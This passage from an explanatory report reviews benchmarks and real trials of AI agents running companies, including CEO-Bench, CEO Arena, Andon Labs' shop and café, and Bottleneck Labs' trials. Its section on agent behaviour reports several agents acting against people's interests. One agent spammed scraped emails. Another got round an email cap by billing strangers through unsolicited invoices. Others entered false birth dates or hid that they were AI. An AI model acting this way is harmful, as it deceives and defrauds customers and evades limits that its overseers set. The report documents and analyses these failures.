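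Similar judgements also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two models' rankings each correlate at 0.70 with the actual results. Averaging the rankings raises that correlation to only about 0.72 if they correlate at 0.90 with each other, compared with about 0.81 if they correlate at 0.50. This may help explain why combining forecasters did not beat the best model in the Kickstarter test.

Firms that give AI their own information should get more varied advice than the models gave about Kickstarter, where every forecaster read the same 500 words. A firm that knows its largest customer is about to leave will get different advice from one that doesn't. In the Kickstarter paper, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde expect the advantage to move to firms that have private data, frame problems in unusual ways and can act quickly on a forecast. All of these depend partly on people, so better AI forecasts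 could make the remaining differences between management teams matter more.

Some advice keeps its value no matter how many firms receive it. If an AI notices that a proposed factory site floods every few years, the firm avoids the flood losses even if every rival's AI would have noticed too. Shared advice is least valuable where profit depends on seeing something that others have missed, which is also where Felin and Holweg think AI is weakest.

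### What a single choice leaves out

In most of these tests, someone had already narrowed the decision down. The Kickstarter forecasters had to say which of two projects would raise more money, and couldn't answer that both were poor investments. A chief executive who correctly ranks three possible factory sites can still ruin the firm by building a factory when it shouldn't build one at all. Ranking also leaves out price. At five times the price, the most promising start-up may be a worse purchase than the tenth most promising.

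The Kickstarter forecasts didn't affect one another, but a firm's strategic decisions do. A firm that spends $100 million on a factory can't spend the same money on a merger, and its rivals may respond by cutting prices or building elsewhere. Tests that last many simulated months capture more of these effects, because early choices limit later ones. Results also depend on how well a decision is carried out. An executive who picks the second-best site but persuades the best engineers to move there may do better than one who picks the best site and loses them.

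These tests provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. In the Kickstarter test, ranking the worst project first would only have lowered the AI's score, so the test could not have detected a ruinous mistake.

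## How AI performs when it runs a simulated company

When an AI runs a simulated company, a program keeps the accounts and simulates customers, suppliers and competitors. The AI reads the records available to it, sets prices and budgets, places orders, and tells the program to move forward by a week or a year. The program calculates the results and returns new records. At the end, it scores the company, usually by how much money is left.

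### Two business-school games

Between February and July 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had 344 students and bank executives play a game in which each ran a car maker in a simulated American market. Players tried to raise their company's market value for as long as possible before a virtual board fired them. The researchers then had GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, play the same game. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that the AI did better than people on profit and market share but coped badly with sudden shocks.

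The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), which reprints the researchers' article, says they compared GPT-4o with only four of the players, the two best students and the two best executives. GPT-4o beat them on nearly every measure, but the board fired it sooner than the students. It had pursued growth so hard that it had little protection when demand collapsed, as it did in the Covid-19 pandemic. The students had avoided rigid contracts and kept their inventories low. The board also fired the two executives sooner than the students, so experienced people make this mistake too. Four people are too few to support a general conclusion, and one of the researchers founded the company that made the game and sells similar simulations to firms.

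In a much larger study, *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) compared the results of 34 models playing Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching game, with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. The player runs a battery maker for eight years. An established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, but its sales drop around the fourth year. A newer technology needs several years of research before many customers want it, and the player never has enough money to fund everything.

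Because advice on winning the game is public, Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company, its products and its customers. When they asked six models about the game by its real name, four gave detailed descriptions that matched the teaching materials, but none of the six could give useful information about the disguised version.

The score averages total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the new technology, each scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Several models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the students' average, but stronger models from later that year, including GPT-5, fell below it. These later models made good profits from the old batteries but neglected the new ones. GPT-5 explained one such decision by writing "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC is the disguised name of the new technology).

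The scoring method explains some of this. A company that scores 1 for profit and 0.2 on each of the other two measures averages 0.47, while one that scores 0.6 on all three averages 0.6. Nobody told the students or the models which result mattered most, so a player who cared only about profit would look like a poor strategist. Few other tests give players any choice of aim. But a different aim doesn't fully explain GPT-5's result. When Allen and McDonald told the models to emphasise the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly and still trailed the early-2025 models playing without that hint. With the hint, o3-mini did much worse because it spent too much on the new batteries, ran losses and was fired.

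The students also had an advantage because they were taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones, which probably led them to expect such a shift in the game. Allen and McDonald therefore treat the human scores as context rather than a fair comparison. Their results show that a model can improve at science and mathematics without improving at this kind of decision, though the results include no models from 2026.

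### CEO-Bench

CEO-Bench, the 500-day simulation of a software company, is much more detailed. Researchers at Princeton University published it in June 2026. The AI starts with $1 million and no customers, and it sells subscriptions. It can write programs to study the company's database and to combine the 34 tools it is given. If the company's cash falls below zero, it is bankrupt and the run ends.

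The simulated market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the AI can discover only by paying for research. It never sees what customers would pay or what quality they expect, and has to infer this from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. An ordinary customer *i* subscribes at price *C* only if

*C* ≤ *c*ᵢ and *Q* ≥ *R*ᵢ(*C*),

where *c*ᵢ is the most the customer will pay, *Q* is the quality the customer perceives, and *R*ᵢ(*C*) is the lowest quality they will accept at that price. *R*ᵢ(*C*) goes up with the price, and competitors' improvements push it up further over time. The competitors also copy part of the company's own progress, particularly general improvements that benefit every customer.

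Many effects arrive late. The program treats satisfaction as a running average, so last week's service still affects it today. If today counts for 10% of the average, and a spending cut takes service from 10 points above customers' expectations to 10 points below, average satisfaction turns negative only on the seventh day. Customers review their subscriptions only on monthly billing days, so a harmful cut can look like a pure saving for weeks.

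Sixteen models ran the company three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

| Who ran the company | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
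| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 |
| Rule-based baseline | Not applicable | $15.8 million |

Only the top three of the sixteen models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Three others never went bankrupt but lost most of the money. The researchers noticed that another weak performer, Claude Opus 4.7, reacted to trouble mainly by spending less and waiting, which kept its company in business in its best run but didn't make it profitable.

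The best runs overstate how well the models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so its average was about $3.8 million. Three runs are also too few to measure reliability, since a model with a 63% chance of going bankrupt in each run would still survive all three about one time in twenty. All the runs also used the same random seed, the number that determines the program's chance events, so they don't show how the models would do in a different economy.

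Final cash also leaves out what a company could earn after the simulation ends. In its best run, Sol had no customers left by day 420. Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of the simulation, while Fable 5 still had customers in the last week. A buyer would pay more for Fable's company than the difference in cash suggests, because it could go on earning. Running a business down for cash makes sense in a simulation that ends on day 500, but the owners of a real company would also care about its value after that date.

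### How a fixed rule beat every model

The rule-based baseline, which made $15.8 million, uses no AI. It sells three subscriptions at $12, $25 and $55 and targets one group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improvements for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It adjusts its computing capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000.

The rule had two large advantages over the models. The researchers tried 24 versions of it and reported the best, using the same random seed as the AI runs. They also let it advertise in the channel that works best for its customers, which the models had to find out themselves. The result shows that there was a simple and very profitable way to run this company, and that none of the sixteen models found one as good. Given those advantages, it doesn't show that a manager could have written down a simple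 rule in advance and beaten the AI.

The rule's success also shows that the simulation rewards product improvements made for one group, which are harder for competitors to copy. About 97% of the rule's product development spending goes to these improvements. In their best runs, Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups, Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt within two months every time, spent 11%.

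The researchers linked three other behaviours to success by comparing Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with weaker models. The two stronger models put more of their advertising into the best channel for each group (random choice would have put 20% there). They forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead much more accurately. They also planned for more contingencies, which the researchers measured partly by how often the word "if" appeared in the models' notes. All three behaviours seem useful in a real executive. But counting "if" is a crude measure of planning, and a comparison of five models can't show that any of these behaviours caused the profits.

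The researchers estimate that a company in this simulation could end with as much as $2.2 billion, nearly two hundred times Fable 5's best result. They add up the most that all 26 groups would pay, about $6.7 billion, and subtract roughly $2.2 billion in costs. They then cut the remaining $4.5 billion by about half to allow for delays, negotiations and unhappy customers. The calculation assumes, among other things, that the company wins every customer it could and loses none. The estimate is a rough ceiling that no person or program has come close to, so it is a poor guide to how well a good human executive would do.

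The researchers have also heavily revised the models' results. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported an earlier version, in which Fable 5 made $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million. All three beat the rule, which made $15.8 million in both versions. In the latest version no model beats it, and GPT-5.5, previously third, made $33,000 at best. Anyone who quotes CEO-Bench for or against AI executives should check which version the figures come from.

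The software used to run a model can also affect its results. When the researchers ran Fable 5 and Sol through Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own programming tools, the models took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse. The researchers suspect the cause was the tools' instructions, which were written for software engineering. In the main test, the software clears the AI's working memory every simulated week, keeping only a file of notes the AI writes to itself. A poor result can therefore come from bad notes or unsuitable software as well as from bad judgement.

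### Shorter runs and a vending machine

The researchers also tried a 50-day version, and none of the models they tested finished with more money than it started with. They conclude that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. But 50 days may be too short for this company to make money. In Fable 5's best full-length run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 while the model paid for advertising and development, and only later grew to $12.6 million.

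Removing the competitor, which kept raising customers' expectations, helped more and made the company much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in adjusting a plan when conditions change, which an executive whose factory lasts ten years would have to do repeatedly.

In Vending-Bench 2, a simpler test by the AI company Andon Labs, the AI starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Claude Fable 5 ended with an average of about $5,700 over five runs. Once it had found suppliers and products that worked, it could make money by restocking and selling, so its balance grew fairly steadily.

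The growth is proportionally almost as large as in Fable's best CEO-Bench run, where cash grew nearly thirteenfold. But the vending machine result averages all five runs, whereas one of Fable's three software companies went bankrupt. AI seems to be much more dependable when good decisions bring results soon and it can repeat them. The vending machine test may also be too easy. According to The Decoder, the Princeton researchers think its suppliers, played by another AI model, can be persuaded by promises that no real supplier would believe.

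### CEO Arena

The rival in CEO-Bench is part of the program, whereas in CEO Arena, released in September 2026, different AI models run most of the eight competing companies. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and the same resources, and sets its prices, stock levels, advertising, research and service once a week. It can see its own records and public prices but not its rivals' plans.

Customers choose among the companies' products, or buy nothing. If *v* measures how attractive an offer is, the chance that a customer picks offer *i* is

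*P*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ) / (exp(*v*₀) + Σ exp(*v*ₖ)),

where *v*₀ is the attraction of buying nothing and the sum covers every offer on the market. If there are two offers, and each is exactly as attractive as buying nothing, each gets a third of the customers. If one company improves its offer enough to double exp(*v*), it gets half and its rival gets a quarter. Half of its new customers come from the rival, and the other half would have bought nothing.

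A company's profit can't show whether its AI created new business or took it from rivals. To separate the two, Yan and colleagues rerun the market with a fixed rule in place of one company's AI, keeping the random seed and the AI models at the other seven companies the same. The AI's own gain is its company's result minus the result under the fixed rule. Its effect on rivals is the change in the other seven companies' combined results. Because rivals are free to react, this change includes the effects of any price cuts or spending the AI provokes.

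The main test covers nine line-ups in each of three simulated economies, for a total of 27 markets and 216 company results, 24 for each contestant. The table shows money in thousands of dollars. A company's result is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value.

| Who ran the company | Average result | Bankruptcies in 24 runs | Gain over the rule | Effect on seven rivals | Effect on whole market |
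|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 0 | 116 | 350 | 467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 0 | 132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 0 | 23 | 134 | 157 |
| Fixed rule | −47 | 0 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 1 | 14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0 | −53 | 109 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 3 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 3 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 9 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

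Three of the eight models beat the rule on average results. DeepSeek V4 Flash also came out slightly ahead of it in the direct swap. The rule lost money, as did 145 of the 216 companies. Astra's average gain was about 23% of its starting cash. The lead of Astra and Sol looks solid, since both stayed profitable on average when Yan and colleagues reran one of the economies twice. Qwen's small profit turned into a loss in one of the reruns.

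The rule in CEO Arena is a fairer opponent than the one in CEO-Bench, because Yan and colleagues chose it in a separate search before the main test. But they chose it in markets with nine companies and then used it in markets with eight, where each company had more customers to compete for, so the match is still imperfect. CEO Arena also leaves out Anthropic's strongest models, so Claude Sonnet 5's eighth place is a poor guide to how Fable would have done.

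Astra and Sol made similar gains in different ways. Astra kept cutting unused capacity and excess stock. Sol spent more on advertising and capacity, sold more, and shrank when demand weakened. When Astra replaced the rule, rival companies lost some revenue but reduced their spending by more, so they were better off. When Sol replaced it, they lost more revenue than they saved. An owner with shares only in the company run by the model would do about equally well with either, but an investment fund that owned all eight companies would have reason to prefer Astra.

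Customers might disagree with the fund. CEO Arena adds up company earnings but doesn't measure how well customers do. If rivals are better off because they spend less on research and marketing, their customers may be getting worse products. Economists would want to check this before calling Astra's effect on the market good.

Yan and colleagues also looked for models that consistently helped or harmed a particular rival. In four of 56 pairings, the average effect over five runs was larger than its standard deviation. The researchers suggest explanations, such as one model following another's price cuts. But with only five runs per pair, chance alone would produce about five such pairings, so these four are weak evidence that any model consistently helps or harms a particular rival. The totals for whole markets are more informative, though even there Sol's effect was positive in one of the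 three economies.

Sol went bankrupt in two of three runs of CEO-Bench but in none of 24 runs of CEO Arena. In CEO-Bench it had to spend heavily to find its first customers, whereas a CEO Arena company starts with an established business. An AI that does well running one kind of company may therefore still bankrupt another.

### Advisers who disagree

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes another test called CEO-BENCH, which measures something different from the Princeton one. The AI moves money between the divisions of an invented company, while the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing give it conflicting advice, each based on information the others lack. A fixed set of rules then scores how well the AI weighs the advice, how bold its plan is given the company's condition, whether it takes account of earlier decisions, and whether it stays within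 the financial limits.

This is closer to a real boardroom, where the finance chief worries about debt and the marketing chief about missing an opportunity. All but 5 of the models' 65 plans met the limits. Their other mistakes were of three kinds.

Some plans followed a single adviser. In one case, a company with about eight months of cash and heavy debts had a promising division in a growing market. The marketing chief wanted to move 20–25% of the company's resources into it, the finance chief warned that a large shift could alarm the lenders, and the technology chief said the division could absorb only six percentage points for now. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, as the marketing chief wanted, and scored 54 out of 100. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85.

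Excessive caution was a more common fault. Under the scoring rules, 21 of the 65 plans were not bold enough for the company's situation, most often when the signals were mixed. In 10 plans, the models also failed to account for the company's history, for example by giving more money to a division that earlier rounds had already overloaded. Some models alternated between funding a division and cutting it.

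The scores depend heavily on what Dai and colleagues consider a good plan. They favour bold plans, partly on the basis of research by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that firms that moved more capital between divisions created more value. That could be because moving capital helps, or because firms with better opportunities have more reason to move it. The scoring rules also seem less strict for some advisers than for others. Gemma, a small Google model, scored 82 for moving 14% in the case above, apparently all to the division that could absorb only six points.

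Dai and colleagues also report that models that engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively, but the models' average scores don't show this trade-off. Across the five models, those that were better at weighing advice also tended to score higher on boldness, with a correlation of about 0.86. The trade-off may exist within individual cases, but one attempt per case from five models is too little data to tell.

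The largest limitation is that all five models are small or old by late-2026 standards. One, Nvidia's Nemotron, has only 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Each model also plays all four advisers and the chief executive in a single answer, so no adviser can argue back. The test is useful mainly because it identifies mistakes that a board could look for in a stronger system.

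### What a simulated company leaves out

A simulated company can make or lose money only in ways that its designers wrote down in advance. The AI may not know these rules at first, but it can discover them by experiment. Even the pandemic in the Cambridge simulation was one that its designers had already lived through. Csaszar and colleagues preferred to use live Kickstarter projects for their own test because, they point out, a simulation measures performance against known payoffs rather than foresight about real uncertainty.

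CEO-Bench represents the whole product by one measure of quality, because the Princeton researchers found no reliable way to judge a proposal for a different kind of product. An AI can therefore spend more on improving its software but can't invent something its competitors have overlooked, so the benchmark doesn't test Felin and Holweg's main objection to AI strategists. It also omits fundraising, security and legal compliance to limit the cost of each run.

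In a simulated company, decisions take effect without anyone having to agree to them. Spending $6,000 a day on development improves the product at a rate fixed by a formula, and no engineer resigns over a bad plan. Nobody hides bad news from the chief executive or tries to take the job. Real chief executives spend most of their time with other people, so these tests cover a small part of their week. But they include some of the harder decisions, such as how much to invest before the returns are visible.

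Both benchmarks also set the company's goal in advance. In CEO-Bench, the goal is to have as much cash as possible on day 500, and CEO Arena also counts the value of unsold stock. Neither requires the AI to decide whether the company should take less profit to keep its staff, or whether it should exist at all. They therefore test long-horizon management much better than strategic judgement.

If an AI bankrupts a simulated company whose staff obey instantly and whose records are complete, owners have little reason to trust it with a more complicated one, unless they can trace the failure to the software around the AI. Success is weaker evidence, because a real company has difficulties that the simulation leaves out.

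It is also unclear how the models compare with people, because neither CEO-Bench nor CEO Arena has published results for human players. Dai and colleagues list a human comparison as future work. An experienced executive might easily beat Fable 5's $12.6 million, or might go bankrupt by day 100. At one hour per simulated week, a person would need about 71 hours for a single run, and a meaningful comparison would require several runs in different economies.

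The games that include human players have mixed results. Neither people nor AI clearly won in the car maker and battery company games, but human experts did far better than AI in the theme-park game of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues. All of the models tested are now at least a year old, and most of the human players were students.

Developers could probably raise the scores quickly by letting models practise. A simulator can replay the same 500 days repeatedly, and the Princeton researchers needed only 24 attempts to find a fixed rule that beat every model. But a model trained that way might mainly learn the formulas of one simulator. Researchers would have to test it on companies with different rules to see whether it had learned anything more general. So far, the models in these studies have handled such companies very unevenly.

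## What happened when AI ran real businesses

Since 2025, a few companies have given AI agents real money and put them in charge of small businesses with real customers. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine simulation, has run most of these trials. The businesses range from an office fridge to a café with staff, and none is nearly as large as a firm that might build a second factory. But the agents can face problems that simulations mostly leave out, such as staff who arrive late, websites that lock them out and customers who try to cheat them.

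### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payments. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler.

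Claudius lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others soon wanted one too, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could take one for free. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

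The second phase used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and added machines in New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. People still checked every purchase, delivered the goods and got Claudius out of awkward deals.

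Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and approved or refused requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved nearly 90% of the requests for leniency. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash.

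Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so the boss had many of the same weaknesses as the employee. Firms that hope to have one copy of a model supervise another should expect the same problem. Anthropic helped Claudius more by telling it to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price than by giving it a boss. The instruction made its prices higher and its promises more realistic.

### A shop and a café with staff

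Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco for Andon Market. They gave $100,000, a company credit card and the job of opening the store to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna hires staff, chooses stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers. Andon Labs is the clerks' legal employer and guarantees their wages, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

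The shop opened in April 2026. A New York Times reporter found no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left by September and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. At that pace, the $100,000 would last about one year of the three-year lease.

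The shop was still open in December and had moved to Claude Fable 5.2. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows a tablet on the counter with an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that is the remaining budget, the shop has been losing money faster since September, but the figure could also be its total sales.

It is unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. SFGate reported that people still have to approve its decisions. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI held a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instruction to check something in the back because doing so would leave the sales floor unattended. But he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off. Luna seems passable at a middle manager's coordinating work and much worse at choosing what the shop should sell.

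Mona, the AI agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. People make the food and take Mona's instructions over Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the café took $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of its budget in its first weeks. Some of the money had gone on setting up, so an early loss was no surprise. Three days after Landymore's article, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a much more positive account.

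By November, about seven months after opening, the café still wasn't profitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. The early sales of $5,700 came to roughly $200 a day. Ten customers would have to spend $20 each to match that, so sales have probably fallen, perhaps because the novelty has worn off. Cheaper models would not make the café profitable, because even with a free model, ten purchases at $10 each would not pay one barista for a full shift.

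### A few days to make money

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol an iPhone app with 61 users, along with $350, a computer and 24 hours to grow the business. Its report, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, says the app gained five users and no new revenue. The agent spent $99.50 on a service that supplies app testers, and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to pay for the app. In the last twelve hours, it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, which presumably includes about $350 for running the model.

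Bottleneck Labs then gave seven leading models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. This time the agents had to start their own businesses. According to the company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. One agent took in $5, which it had paid to itself. Two agents invoiced strangers for a total of $12,431. Almost all the agents chose to pause for most of the three days, and one paused for more than 40 hours straight.

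The seven agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, but running the models cost about $2,800. That is $133 per agent per day, or nearly $49,000 per agent per year. The estimate of savings for a small owner-run firm allowed $5,000 a year for model fees, which would pay for about five weeks of one of these agents.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published the largest trial, MMM-Bench, on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way to take payments. The agents chose what to sell, but they could not contact strangers to find customers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and could not sell anything a customer could get from a chatbot. Andon Labs allowed no human help, though Astra filed 21 requests for it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents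 Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

All 15 businesses lost money. The table takes losses from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* and revenue from Faisal. Spending is the sum of the two.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Revenue per dollar spent | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | 0 cents | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | 41 cents | $203 |
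| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | 9 cents | $256 |

These figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish, so the true losses were larger.

Astra came first because it did the least, spending an average of $65 per business on advertising and interpreting the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A business that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all fifteen. Yet an earlier version of Astra ranks first in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where it ended the simulated year with about $15,500.

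Fable's two best sellers were reports that help builders get permits under energy rules, which brought in $316, and same-day funeral programmes, which brought in $338. The permit business lost $134. The funeral business had the highest revenue but lost $503, more than any other business in the trial, because it spent about $2.50 for every dollar it took in.

All 12 sales came through Google's advertising, and most of Fable's loss came from visitors who clicked but didn't buy. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, whereas Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,642 in revenue. Fable's five businesses would have lost about $14 each instead of $203, not counting the cost of making the extra products and running the model. The 4% probably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers,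 so a person starting from nothing might not reach it either.

### Bad plans and bad memory

Many of the agents chose a poor business. In the seven-model trial, one sold rewritten résumés, another sold reviews of public software code, and a third offered to improve web pages. Language models do all of these well, but a firm can't charge much for them because potential customers already have chatbots that can do the same work for a few dollars. MMM-Bench ruled out such products, which may be one reason it produced some sales.

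Other mistakes that looked like bad strategy may have come from limited memory. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it loses anything older unless the agent has saved it in notes. Landymore reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press Mona lost track of old orders once they fell outside this limit.

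Luna had a similar problem with staff discipline. In August it dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Pandey writes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, and that such agents struggle to act unless someone prompts them. A manager that has to wait for a prompt can't do much of an executive's job, because executives have to notice threats such as a new competitor without being told.

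Firms can fix many memory failures with ordinary software. Claudius made fewer loss-making sales after its stock list began to show what each item had cost. But better records would not have prevented all of Mona's mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also knew that fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, but chose a bad remedy by buying 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

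### Getting to the customers

Some agents had little chance to sell anything. In the first Bottleneck Labs trial, bot-detection software kept GPT-5.6 Sol from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from creating ads on Apple's and Meta's services. Its bank's card-issuing system was also broken. The agent did get the app onto a forum for patients with irritable bowel syndrome by emailing the forum's founder, who agreed to post about it himself.

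These failures show little about the agents' judgement, because a human founder begins with a phone number, identity documents and friends who might buy something. An AI that took over an established company would inherit its accounts and customers. The agents in MMM-Bench could advertise through Google and made 12 sales. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial made none, and their paid advertisements were shown only 76 times in total.

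The obstacles may not go away, however. Websites block automated visitors because of spam, and the agents sent a great deal of it.

### How the agents behaved

In the seven-model trial, Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers from the website Hacker News and repeatedly sent them offers to rewrite their résumés. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 emailed the owners of software projects until its email services blocked it. It then found that the payment company Stripe would email an invoice to anyone, and sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, for work nobody had ordered. Qwen's reasoning covered whether this was too aggressive and ended with the judgement that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after learning what they were doing, and cancelled the invoices.

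This shows how an agent can get round a limit that people set in advance. The email services had capped how many messages Qwen could send, but nobody had thought to cap invoices.

Other misconduct was less serious. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer reported shoplifting, it tried to hire the customer as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Cash and Claudius also agreed to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna disclosed that it was an AI only when job candidates pressed it, for instance by asking it to turn on its camera.

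The newest models behaved differently in MMM-Bench. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false date, and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon finished more tasks without human help, partly because it acted less scrupulously, but it also lost the most money.

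The instructions may have made the agents' behaviour worse. Bottleneck Labs told the seven agents to make as much money as they could "starting now" and did not ask them to protect the firm's reputation. An agent with a three-day deadline has little reason to consider what customers will think next month. But a good executive would know without being told that billing strangers is wrong.

### How much the losses prove

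A trial that lasts hours can't test long-range judgement. In 77 hours, a business has no time to earn a reputation or win many repeat customers, so it depends almost entirely on advertising. Even a profit over three days would have been weak evidence that an AI could plan a factory. MMM-Bench also began on November 30, during the Christmas shopping season, which may have pushed the agents towards seasonal ideas (one of Fable's businesses was called Santa Picked Up).

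The shop and the café have run for months, but people made the largest decisions before the agents started. Andon Labs decided to open a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and it signed both leases. The AI chose the business only in trials that lasted a few days, so no trial has tested strategic judgement over a long period.

Most human start-ups also lose money early, which is a good defence of the café's first month, when it was buying equipment and had not had time to find regular customers. The defence is weaker for November, because founders usually accept early losses in the expectation that sales will grow, and the café's sales seem to have shrunk. High rent and wages, which Andon Labs blames for the losses at both the shop and the café, are normal costs of such businesses that a competent owner would have to cover.

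None of the trials had a human control group. A person with $1,000, 77 hours and no right to contact strangers might well have lost money too. All fifteen businesses lost money, but fifteen is a small sample. If each had an independent 18% chance of making a profit, all fifteen would still lose money about one time in twenty. A single model running five businesses would lose money on all of them about as often, even if each had a 45% chance of profit. Andon Labs could test whether people would do better by giving fifteen of them the same money, rules and deadline.

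The aims of the trials also matter, because a shop that doesn't try hard to sell will probably lose money under any manager. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs does not regard its San Francisco shop as a commercial venture and wants to document how agents fail. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) quotes a member of staff as saying, "We're not pushing sales."

These objections explain some of the losses, but not the egg order or the invoices. Even without a control group, it is clear that an experienced café manager would not order eggs without a way to cook them.

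### Where AI has made a profit

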